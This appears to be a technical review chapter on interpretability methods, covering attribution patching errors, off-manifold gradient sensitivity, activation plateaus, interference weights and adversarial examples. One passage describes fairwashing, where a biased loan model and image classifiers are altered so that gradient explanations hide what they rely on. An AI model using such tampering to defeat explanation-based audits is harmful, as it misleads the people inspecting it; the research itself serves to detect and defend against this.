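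In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic comparison of attribution patching with full activation replacement, using Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. One prompt pair asked which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. Others involved working out who received a drink, choosing between "a" and "an", or continuing unrelated passages of text. The researchers treated neurons, or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, as separate components at each token position.

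They then asked how many forward passes a researcher would need to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects, checking components from highest to lowest estimated effect. This measure penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, because an overestimated component wastes one check, while the researcher might not reach an underestimated one until after checking nearly everything else.

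Attribution patching beat every alternative tested, including patching components in random groups, but it missed some important components, especially keys and queries. Many of these misses involved large changes in attention weights, as expected from saturation. The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly after each change to a key or query, and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the two-key example, this replaces the estimate of −0.005 with the true value of −0.999 before the gradient is used. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

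Cancellation caused a separate group of misses. A component's direct effect on the output can have the opposite sign from its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, giving −0.999, the estimated total is 0.001, a hundredth of the true total.

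The second repair, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculates the estimate each time and averages the absolute values. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, that effect can't cancel the direct one. GradDrop requires one extra backward pass per layer. Kramár and colleagues called attribution patching with both repairs AtP\*.

The evidence for cancellation is suggestive. Among neurons, GradDrop corrected three particularly large misses. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect effects.

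GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. They recommended the full AtP\* for single prompt pairs, the attention repair alone for attention components over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs. They judged each method by how well it ranked components, and did not test whether its estimated effects were the right size. A good ranking is enough for choosing which components to patch, but not for reporting the estimates themselves.

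### How large are the errors?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each combination, they took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. Attribution patching's error ranged from 7% to 69%. The table shows results for five of the combinations and includes two other methods, which use gradients from several points between the two activations.

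| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, ten steps | Curvature correction, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1% | 33.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% |

The indirect-object task uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the later-year task, the model completes a sentence about a war with a year after the one in which the war began.

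Path methods nearly eliminate the error on the first two rows but barely reduce it on the last. The last result is odd because Zhang and Wang interpolated one head at a time, so by completeness the integral should equal the effect of the patch, given enough steps. Using only ten steps probably doesn't explain the remaining error, since two different methods stop at almost the same error in both factual-recall rows. A mismatch between the change the patch makes and the change the gradients follow would produce this pattern, and numerical problems could too. Until someone finds the cause, the factual-recall figures are weak evidence about saturation.

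In GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, attribution patching clearly failed on head 11 in layer 4. It underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, whereas real patching ranked it seventh. A curvature correction moved it up to 12th. Despite this serious error on one head, attribution patching still found 19 of the 20 most important heads in this test.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network along the patch was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%. Repairs at the component, such as recomputing its attention weights, can therefore remove only the errors that arise there.

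The one-step curvature correction can also increase the error. For Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the patch was too large for a formula based on derivatives at one end of it. The correction does nothing where the function is exactly flat. For example, the first and second derivatives of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) are both zero at x = 2.

Integrated gradients with ten steps takes ten backward passes per head when it handles the heads one at a time, while patching a head takes one forward pass. Patching is therefore the better choice for measuring the effect of a particular head. Gradients save computation only when one calculation covers many components.

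A modest number of real patches can also correct the gradient estimates for unpatched components. In a GPT-2 example, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Each component's error was similar across prompts, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove it. Corrections learned from a few prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% on the indirect-object task with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers suspect that measuring only components with large estimates biased the corrections.

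### Estimates that run the wrong way

Attribution patching can also rank components worse than chance. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained five copies of a tiny two-layer transformer to track nested brackets, replaced each component's activation with its average, and compared the resulting change in loss with the change predicted from the gradient. Loss, which training minimises, here measures how little probability the model gives to the right answers. The correlations across components were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59, so in three of the five networks, components with larger predicted effects tended to have smaller measured ones.

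On Pythia-70m, a small language model, the correlation was 0.05 and the predictions were 10 to 100 times too small. Integrated gradients with 32 steps had a correlation of 0.98 on Pythia-70m and more than 0.9995 on the bracket models.

McCann attributes the failure to convergence, arguing that gradients near the end of training are small and noisy, so they can't predict the effect of a large change. This argument needs a further step, because training drives the average gradient with respect to the *weights* towards zero, and attribution patching uses gradients with respect to *activations*. For the bracket models, that step is saturation at the output. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. The bracket models were more than 99.99% accurate, so if they were also confident, that difference was close to zero on almost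 every input. All the gradients further back would then be tiny too, including those for components the model needed.

If this is right, the choice of output measure matters as much as the stage of training. Unlike the loss, the difference between two output scores doesn't flatten out as the model becomes certain.

Output saturation is a less convincing explanation for Pythia-70m, which rarely gives any next word a probability close to 1 in ordinary text. But that test had only six data points, one for each of the model's layers, and used eight passages of text. Whole layers are also large components, and Kramár and colleagues had warned that the linear approximation might be worse for those. They tested fully trained Pythia models and found attribution patching useful for small components, so McCann's results don't show that it fails on trained networks in general.

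The near-perfect score for integrated gradients mainly confirms that 32 steps are enough, as McCann acknowledges. It does not show that the method discovered how the models work. McCann moved one component at a time from its average to its actual value, so by completeness the result had to match the ablation.

### From components to circuits

Researchers often want to find a circuit, a small part of a network that carries out a task, rather than a list of important components. *Edge attribution patching*, or EAP, applies the gradient estimate to the connections between components. For a connection from u to v, it multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient of the output measure with respect to v's input. A variant, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average, usually over inputs whose embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) lie between those of the two prompts.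 *Beyond Patching* (2026) motivates the averaging by noting that a single gradient underestimates connections that matter if the output measure is flat at the original input.

EAP-IG is meant to average gradients at several points between the two inputs, and with one step there is nothing to average. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that a benchmark's one-step version takes its gradient at the contrasting input, while plain EAP takes it at the original. In our first example, this would change the estimate from 0 to twice the true effect.

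Even when the gradient is measured at several steps along the path, it can be close to zero at many of them. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that, in a GPT-2 example, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method, EAP-GP, builds a path that depends on the model. Each step moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its output on the contrasting prompt.

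The researchers tested each method by keeping only the 2.5% of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 connections that it selected and feeding the rest activations from the contrasting prompt. A score of 100% means the circuit formed by the kept connections performs as well as the full model, and 0% means it does no better than the full model does on the contrasting prompt.

| Method | Indirect object | Later year | Time on indirect object |
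|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 seconds |

The adaptive path makes a large difference on the indirect-object task but adds little on the later-year task, where plain gradients are nearly sufficient. Using more than five steps sometimes lowered EAP-GP's scores.

EAP-GP multiplies the straight-line change in the activation by gradients from a different path, so its scores no longer have to add up to the change in the output. Its path also can't start where the gradient is exactly zero, as at x = 2 in the ReLU example, because there is no direction to follow. The method therefore helps with nearly flat regions, like those of softmax, but not with exactly flat ones.

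*MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), offers a broader comparison. It covers four tasks, including arithmetic and school science questions, on models from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For each method, it builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and computes two scores. CPR rewards circuits that do well on the task, and CMD measures how far their behaviour departs from the full model's. The best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, which include EAP-IG, and methods that learn which parts of the network to keep.

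A trained attribution method has since outperformed integrated gradients. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains the method instead of deriving the scores from a fixed formula. On MIB and an extended version of it, the trained method beat the runner-up by 46% to 343%, depending on the model and benchmark. Its competitors included a version of integrated gradients that the researchers had tuned themselves.

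A high CPR is imperfect evidence of causal use, because a circuit can score well by leaving out components that push the model towards wrong answers, even though the model uses those components on every input. CMD penalises these omissions, so it is the better score for explaining what a model ordinarily does.

Finding good circuits also differs from estimating individual effects. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM, which changes how gradients pass through softmax, and tested it on MIB. When Zhang and Wang used GIM to estimate the effects of individual heads, it did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 model–task combinations. They note that GIM was designed for a different goal.

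### When path methods return zero too

Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by x_i − x_i′, so a feature that equals its baseline value always gets a score of zero. The usual baseline for images is solid black. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, show that in a picture of a Doberman, this baseline gives no credit to the black parts of the dog and some to the white background. Researchers also use white, blurred and random images, as well as images from the training data, and Zhuo and Ge report no consensus on which baseline is best.

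A baseline can also lie in the same flat region as the input. If x is 2 and the baseline is 1.5, the gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is zero along the whole path, so the score is zero too. Training-set averages are risky baselines because the average may already produce the full effect, which is also why mean ablation could miss the variable a in the three-variable example.

With several features, the credit each one gets depends on the path between the endpoints as well as the endpoints themselves. In the product x₁x₂, moving both inputs from 0 to 1 along a straight line splits the credit equally. If x₁ moves first, its gradient is x₂, which is still 0, so x₁ gets no credit and x₂ gets all of it. Both paths account for the full change of 1, so neither completeness nor the network itself determines which division is right. If natural inputs always changed x₁ before x₂, that would be some reason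 to prefer giving x₂ all the credit.

Features that saturate an output together, like p and q in min(p + q, 1), are harder still. Suppose p and q are both 1, with baselines of 0. If both rise from their baselines together, the gradient is 1 until each reaches ½ and 0 after that, so each feature gets a score of ½. If only p rises and q stays at 1, the sum is always at least 1, so p's score is 0. Patching p alone also leaves the output unchanged, as can happen in real networks with backup components. The integral for p alone already equals the effect of this patch, so a finer path would not help.

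## Measuring sensitivity off the data: directions that natural inputs never vary

Gradients can also be large along directions that play no part in a network's ordinary behaviour, like b in the three-variable example. Testing the model on more natural inputs doesn't reveal this, because its outputs on those inputs don't determine its gradient in directions in which they never vary.

### Two models that agree on all the data

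Suppose every natural input x satisfies n·x = 0 for some fixed unit vector n. The natural inputs then lie on a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, and n points straight out of that surface. Take a linear model f(x) = w·x and define a second model

g(x) = w·x + λ(n·x),

where λ can be any number. On natural inputs the extra term is λ × 0, so f and g give the same output on all of them. But the gradient of f is w, while the gradient of g is w + λn. If λ is large enough, the gradient of g points almost exactly along n. The two models have the same training error and the same test error, and their gradients can have almost nothing in common.

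Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, use this construction to make a sexist loan model look fair. The original model's score is 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. They add the applicant's taxes as a third input. Everyone pays 40% of their income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is 0 for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this quantity gives

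0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × taxes.

No applicant's score changes, and women still score 1.8 points lower than men with the same income. But the gradient with respect to gender is now so small that gender seems hardly to matter.

Multiplying each gradient by the variable's standard deviation, which correctly gave b zero, doesn't help here because income and taxes both vary a great deal, but never independently. Swapping in another applicant's income but keeping the original taxes fails for the same reason. It creates an applicant who can't exist, and the score moves by 400.1 per unit of income. If we swap income and taxes together, the score moves by 0.1, as it should. A test of causal use therefore has to change variables together in the way they change together in natural inputs.

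Anders and colleagues propose discarding the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which the data don't vary. For both loan models, this leaves 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. Each extra unit of income comes with 0.4 extra units of tax, so their combined effect is again 0.1.

Real data rarely lie on a flat surface, but the argument also works for curved ones. If the data form a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, Anders and colleagues prove that, for any target gradient, some other model matches the original on all the data while its gradient is close to the target. The mean squared error between the two gradients, after rescaling, is at most d/D. They also trained image classifiers whose explanation maps showed the number 42 whatever the picture was, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. Removing the off-data part of the gradient made such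 tampering much harder, but finding the surface took 48 hours on four GPUs for one set of small colour photographs.

The proof holds only if n·x is zero or very close to it. If natural inputs varied along n with a standard deviation of just 0.001, a λ of 1,000 would add a term with a standard deviation of 1 to the output, and the models would no longer agree. A low-variance direction can therefore matter if the model is sensitive enough to it.

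### Adding the same amount to every logit

Classifiers and language models give each possible answer a score, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function s(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the numerator and denominator of the softmax both gain a factor of exp(s(x)), which cancels. The gradient of each logit, however, gains ∇s(x), which can be anything. In the loan example the two models differ on impossible applicants, but here the probabilities agree on every input.

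*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with an image classifier and Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions behind a score. The heatmaps were meant to locate a soccer ball. After the researchers altered the classifier, the heatmaps based on logits changed, but its probabilities and the heatmaps based on them did not. Using the difference between two logits easily avoids the problem, because s(x) cancels there too.

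Gradients of the loss are unaffected by this shift, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that they can be misleading too. Two losses can be nearly equal on every possible input and still have very different gradients. Suppose we add a fine ripple, ε sin(mx), to a loss that depends on one input x. This changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change the slope by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, those limits are 0.001 and 10.

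Researchers built all of these examples on purpose, so they are little evidence about ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret found it puzzling that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers look so orderly. They suspected that training incidentally makes the logits track how probable an image is, and tested this on networks trained in different ways. In one experiment, they used each network's gradients to choose pixels that an ordinary network could do without. The ordinary network's own gradients were worse at identifying these pixels than those of a network trained to have small gradients. Some of what the ordinary network's gradients picked up was therefore irrelevant to how it classified the images, although this test can't distinguish unexercised directions from other sources of error, such as saturation.

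### What training does to an unused direction

In the linear model y = w·x, the gradient with respect to the input is w, and the gradient with respect to the weights is x. Changing the weights along n therefore changes y in proportion to n·x, which is 0 on all the training data. Gradient descent on this data doesn't move the weights along n, so n·w keeps its initial value. But n·w is also the model's sensitivity to input changes along n. Unless something else shrinks it, such as a penalty on large weights, the trained model keeps a sensitivity left over from its random starting weights. This leftover sensitivity will usually be modest, unlike the factor of 1,000 in the loan example.

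Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, found something similar in a non-linear network with 4,810 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They computed the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the trained parameters with respect to their starting values. Its singular values give the factor by which training stretches or shrinks a small change to the starting parameters, in each of 4,810 perpendicular directions. In about 3,000 of these directions, the singular value was extremely close to 1 and the change kept its direction, so training left it almost unaltered.

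The researchers then shifted the trained parameters along each direction. Shifts along the roughly 3,000 untouched directions barely changed predictions on test images. But they affected predictions on white noise about as much as shifts along other directions did, and clearly affected those on digits with inverted colours.

The structure of the images seems to determine which directions training leaves unchanged. Networks with different random starting points had similar sets of unchanged directions, and shuffling the labels made little difference, but a network trained on white noise had hardly any. When Belrose and Scherlis confined training to the unchanged directions, it made little progress unless they allowed it about 4,000 dimensions. Training confined to the remaining directions worked about as well as usual.

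So part of what this network does on strange inputs is left over from its random initialisation. The evidence is indirect for our purposes, because Belrose and Scherlis changed parameters rather than features, and they didn't measure how the trained network responded to unnatural changes in a digit. The network was also tiny. In a second network, with 61,706 parameters, most of the singular values were again close to 1, but computing them took hundreds of CPU-days, and they didn't test what the directions did.

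### Perturbing a language model's activations

In language models, researchers can measure sensitivity more directly by pushing an activation in some direction and seeing how much the output changes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) did this with the smallest version of GPT-2 in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They found that real activations sit on plateaus. When they rotated a real activation towards a random one, the model's predictions hardly changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector instead, the predictions began to change immediately.

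They also reported that pushing one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random vector with realistic statistics. This comparison had a flaw. Moving a fraction t of the way from x to y gives

(1 − t)x + ty,

which adds some of y but also erases some of x. Part of the effect may come from deleting what the model had already computed about its input. In a later note on the report, Heimersheim expressed less confidence in this result.

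Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed the flaw by using directions that don't involve the original activation. They compared three kinds:

- an isotropic direction, drawn at random with no direction favoured over any other;
- a covariance-matched direction, the difference between two random vectors drawn to have the same covariance as real activations, so that it points mostly where activations vary;
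- a real difference, obtained by subtracting one real activation from another.

Across about 2 million tokens of text, covariance-matched directions changed the predictions more on average than isotropic ones of the same length, and about as much as real differences between the activations of two pieces of text. This suggests that in the middle of GPT-2, the effect of a direction depended on how much activations vary along it, and little on whether it came from actual text. The pattern was less clear in individual cases than in the averages.

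Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, measured gradients rather than the effects of finite perturbations. From the third layer of GPT-2 onwards, the loss had a larger gradient along differences between real activations than along either isotropic or covariance-matched directions. This result conflicts with Lee and Heimersheim's on whether differences between real activations are special, though the two teams measured different things. Olmo and colleagues also found that the effect of a perturbation could vary by a factor of 1,000 depending on its direction.

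These results partly support treating sensitivity as a guide to what a model uses. On average, GPT-2 responds more to the kinds of change that natural inputs make. If sensitivity were unrelated to natural variation, isotropic directions should have had as much effect as covariance-matched ones.

The averages are much less informative about particular directions. GPT-2 small has 768-dimensional activations, and a random unit vector typically has a dot product of about 1/√768, or 0.036, with any fixed direction. A random push of length 50 therefore moves the activation by only about 1.8 units along that direction. If the model were extremely sensitive to one direction that natural inputs never vary, random pushes would reveal about 1/28 of that sensitivity. Adversarial inputs show that a deliberate search can find directions that random sampling misses.

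### Flat regions in larger models

Plateaus also appear in models other than GPT-2. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the last token's activation was moved in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. The output typically stayed almost the same at first, changed abruptly somewhere in the middle and then levelled off. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In untrained models, the output changed at a nearly steady rate. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models behaved similarly to OLMo and Qwen2, but Gemma models did not.

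Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured the size of the Jacobian of image classifiers along closed paths through the space of possible images. It was smaller near training images than far from them. A trained network can therefore look sensitive when measured far from its training data, even along a direction in which natural inputs vary.

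Plateaus also make gradients less useful at natural inputs, because they are a form of saturation that involves the whole activation rather than a single feature. *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the flat regions in GPT-2 Large mainly to its feed-forward blocks. Holding the outputs of those blocks fixed removed the plateaus, whereas holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The Jacobians of the feed-forward blocks were small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundaries between them.

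An activation can be made of realistic features and still not lie on a plateau. Researchers often describe activations with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few feature directions from a large dictionary. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from such directions. Even the ones that copied the statistics and geometry of natural combinations lacked the usual plateaus. An experiment that adds or removes features one at a time can therefore move an activation into a region where the model behaves differently than it does on real text, even if every feature is natural.

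The most thorough replication, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), covers six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and again finds plateaus, this time including in a Gemma model. It then examines whether models are more sensitive to single features than to mixtures of features, as theory suggests they might be. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. A network that computes in superposition needs to suppress this noise without suppressing the features themselves.

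To test this, they rotated activations towards pairs of directions and towards mixtures of each pair, and recorded how far they had to go before leaving the plateau. If r₁ and r₂ are the two parts of a perturbation that just leaves the plateau, each divided by the amount needed along that direction alone, their model is

r₁^p + r₂^p = 1.

An even mixture leaves the plateau at the same rescaled length as a single direction if p = 2, and at a greater one if p is greater than 2.

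| Type of direction, in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Difference between prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender | 2.42 |
| Active feature from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 |
| Direction found by searching for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Average difference between randomly paired activations | 2.05 |
| Direction of greatest variance | 2.03 |
| Isotropic random direction | 2.03 |

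For concept directions, the result held in all six models, with a typical p of about 2.3. At that value, an even mixture has to be only about 5% longer than a single direction to leave the plateau.

The low values for directions of greatest variance don't contradict Lee and Heimersheim. The calculation divides out how sensitive the model is to each direction, so p only measures whether single directions have an advantage over mixtures of them. The model could be highly sensitive to a direction of greatest variance, and that direction could still have a p of 2.

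Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take their result as evidence for error correction, but allow that plateaus might have other causes. For example, a model that gives similar answers to similar inputs may need broad flat regions around natural activations whether or not it uses superposition. In preliminary work, they also found directions with a high p that didn't otherwise behave like features. If a model is more sensitive to a direction than to mixtures, that suggests the direction is a feature but doesn't prove that the model uses it.

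Directions with little variance can still matter. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Guda set aside the direction that directly raises the predicted token's score and the few directions along which activations varied most between prompts. The thousands of remaining dimensions each had little variance, but interventions showed that the models needed this remainder at every step of generating text.

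One possible reason is that many small variations add up. Another is that the remainder also includes much of what stays the same from prompt to prompt, because Guda subtracted the average activation before choosing the high-variance directions. A network can depend on such constants, such as b when it is fixed at 1 in the three-variable example. To show that a direction is unexercised, one has to compare its natural variation with the model's sensitivity to it, not just show that its variance is low.

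### Connections between features that are rarely active together

A similar problem arises when researchers try to read a network's circuits from its weights. In Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing, an earlier feature adds a vector to the residual stream, and a later feature takes the dot product of the stream with its own vector. The weight of the direct connection between the features is the dot product of these two vectors. This weight measures sensitivity because it equals the amount the later feature's input would rise if the earlier feature's activation rose by 1.

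When a model represents millions of features in a few thousand dimensions, the feature vectors can't all be perpendicular, so almost every pair of features has some weight connecting them. Many of these are interference weights, which are by-products of that overlap. If a feature for Portuguese poetry and a feature for a programming error are never active on the same input, even a large weight between them has no effect on what the model ordinarily does.

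Anthropic's remedy is to weight connections by how the features are active together on natural text. One version multiplies the weight V by

E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t],

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the earlier and later features and E is the average over natural inputs. If the features are never active together, the result is 0 however large V is.

For example, suppose a later feature has an activation of 1 on 100 inputs and 0 on all others. Earlier feature A connects to it with weight 5 but is active on only one of those 100 inputs. Earlier feature B connects to it with weight 1 and is active on 80 of them. Both earlier features have an activation of 2 whenever they are active.

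| Earlier feature | Raw weight | Average activation when the later feature is active | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A ranks first by raw weight, but B ranks first by weighted score. An experiment that switched A on artificially would make its large weight matter, which is one way to activate a dormant pathway.

The weighting can miss inhibitory connections. If an earlier feature has a strong negative connection that switches a later feature off whenever both would otherwise be active, the two are never active together, and the connection scores 0 even though the network relies on it. To find such connections, researchers have to remove the earlier feature and see whether the later one becomes active.

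Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that interference remains a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general. They say their team turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid it. These graphs trace how features influence one another on a single input. A connection from a feature that is inactive on that input contributes nothing, so most interference drops out, but each graph explains only one example.

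A 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread identified interference weights in a trained transformer by their effect on the training loss. There were helpful and harmful weights at every size, so keeping only the largest would have retained some harmful ones and removed some helpful ones. A weight that makes the loss worse must be changing predictions on the training data, so some interference weights are in causal use.

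## Adversarial perturbations: whether the most sensitive directions are also used

Random pushes mostly miss the direction to which a network is most sensitive. An adversarial perturbation is the result of searching for it. For a classifier f and an image x with correct label y, the search looks for the small change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible:

max L(f(x + δ), y), with no entry of δ larger than ε.

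A linear score shows why such small changes can have a large effect. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that each has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in the score, and that the search may change each by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 0.03. If every number changes by the full amount and the signs of the changes match those of the weights, the score rises by 0.96, whereas changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.02.

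Adversarial perturbations look like the clearest case of sensitivity without use. People see them as faint noise, if at all, and natural data do not determine a model's gradients off the data. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial images leave the data manifold, the lower-dimensional surface on which natural inputs lie. They generated letters by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating characters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the surface exactly. When they moved each adversarial image to the nearest point on the surface, they almost always recovered the original image, which means the perturbations had left the surface at nearly a right angle.

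Stutz and colleagues also searched along the surface, or manifold, by changing the settings that generate an image instead of its pixels. These on-manifold perturbations were harder to find and changed the image recognisably, for example by removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Networks trained on more images made fewer test errors and resisted on-manifold perturbations better, but their resistance to ordinary ones barely changed. On this view, on-manifold adversarial examples are just generalisation errors, and ordinary ones are a separate problem.

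The right angle between the perturbations and the surface is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers held the letter and the font fixed, so the surface has only six dimensions in a space of 784. Any change towards a different letter therefore counts as leaving the surface, and so does nearly all of a random change.

A perturbed image can also fall outside the data distribution even though the model uses every feature that changed. Suppose cats and dogs differ in shape, with a value of 5 for cats and −5 for dogs, and in a faint texture, with 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. A cat with a texture of −0.1 never occurs in the data, but a classifier that gives weight to both features uses texture on every natural picture.

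### Learning from the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations often change properties like this texture. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number f(x) to each image x, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the label y is 1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary changes every image, within the size limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

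In the example, suppose the adversary can shift either property by 0.2. After rescaling, y·f falls from 1 to 0.96 for shape and to −1 for texture. Only shape is robust, although both properties predict the label perfectly on natural images.

To test whether real perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier. They then perturbed each training image until the classifier assigned it to another class, and relabelled it as that class. For example, if the classifier assigned a perturbed picture of a dog to the class "cat", they labelled it "cat", even though it still looked like a dog. They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

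One version chose the new class at random, so the visible content of an image was almost no guide to its label. The other replaced each class with the next one in the list, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
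|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class next in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A network that had learned only the visible content of the third training set would do worse, because it would label every dog as the next class. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also distinguish the classes in natural images. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that classifiers learn to rely on any predictive pattern, including those that people can't see, and that adversarial perturbations exploit this reliance.

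Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. In the random version, robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The objection is weaker against the other version, where a faint trace of the new class would have to outweigh the plainly visible old class.

The experiment supports causal use because it shows that the first classifier responds to patterns that vary between classes in natural images. The patterns changed that classifier's answer, and the second network could apply what it had learned from them to natural images. But the evidence concerns thousands of perturbations together, and many of them could contain no useful pattern. It also doesn't measure how much the first classifier relied on these patterns, because the 63.3% figure comes from a different network that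 had little else to learn from.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the experiment with perturbations that fooled the target network but not ten others trained on the same task. The table compares these perturbations with ordinary ones under the same limit on how much each colour value can change. The last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on the images after each class was relabelled as the next.

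| Perturbation | Fools the target network | Fools a new network the same way | Accuracy on correct labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Chosen not to transfer | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The non-transferring perturbations fooled the target network almost every time, but the next network learned nothing about the true classes from them. It learned from the visible content instead, so it consistently gave the shifted answer. The same classifier therefore had both kinds of weakness, and the search method determined which one was found.

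Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The images were all black or all white with slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task while tolerating changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A deep network was also robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. It became sensitive by memorising the wrong labels, which does not help it tell black from white.

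Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had already found that network designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by perturbations made for the original classifier. They saw the new result as further evidence for this link, because the perturbations didn't transfer and networks learned nothing from them.

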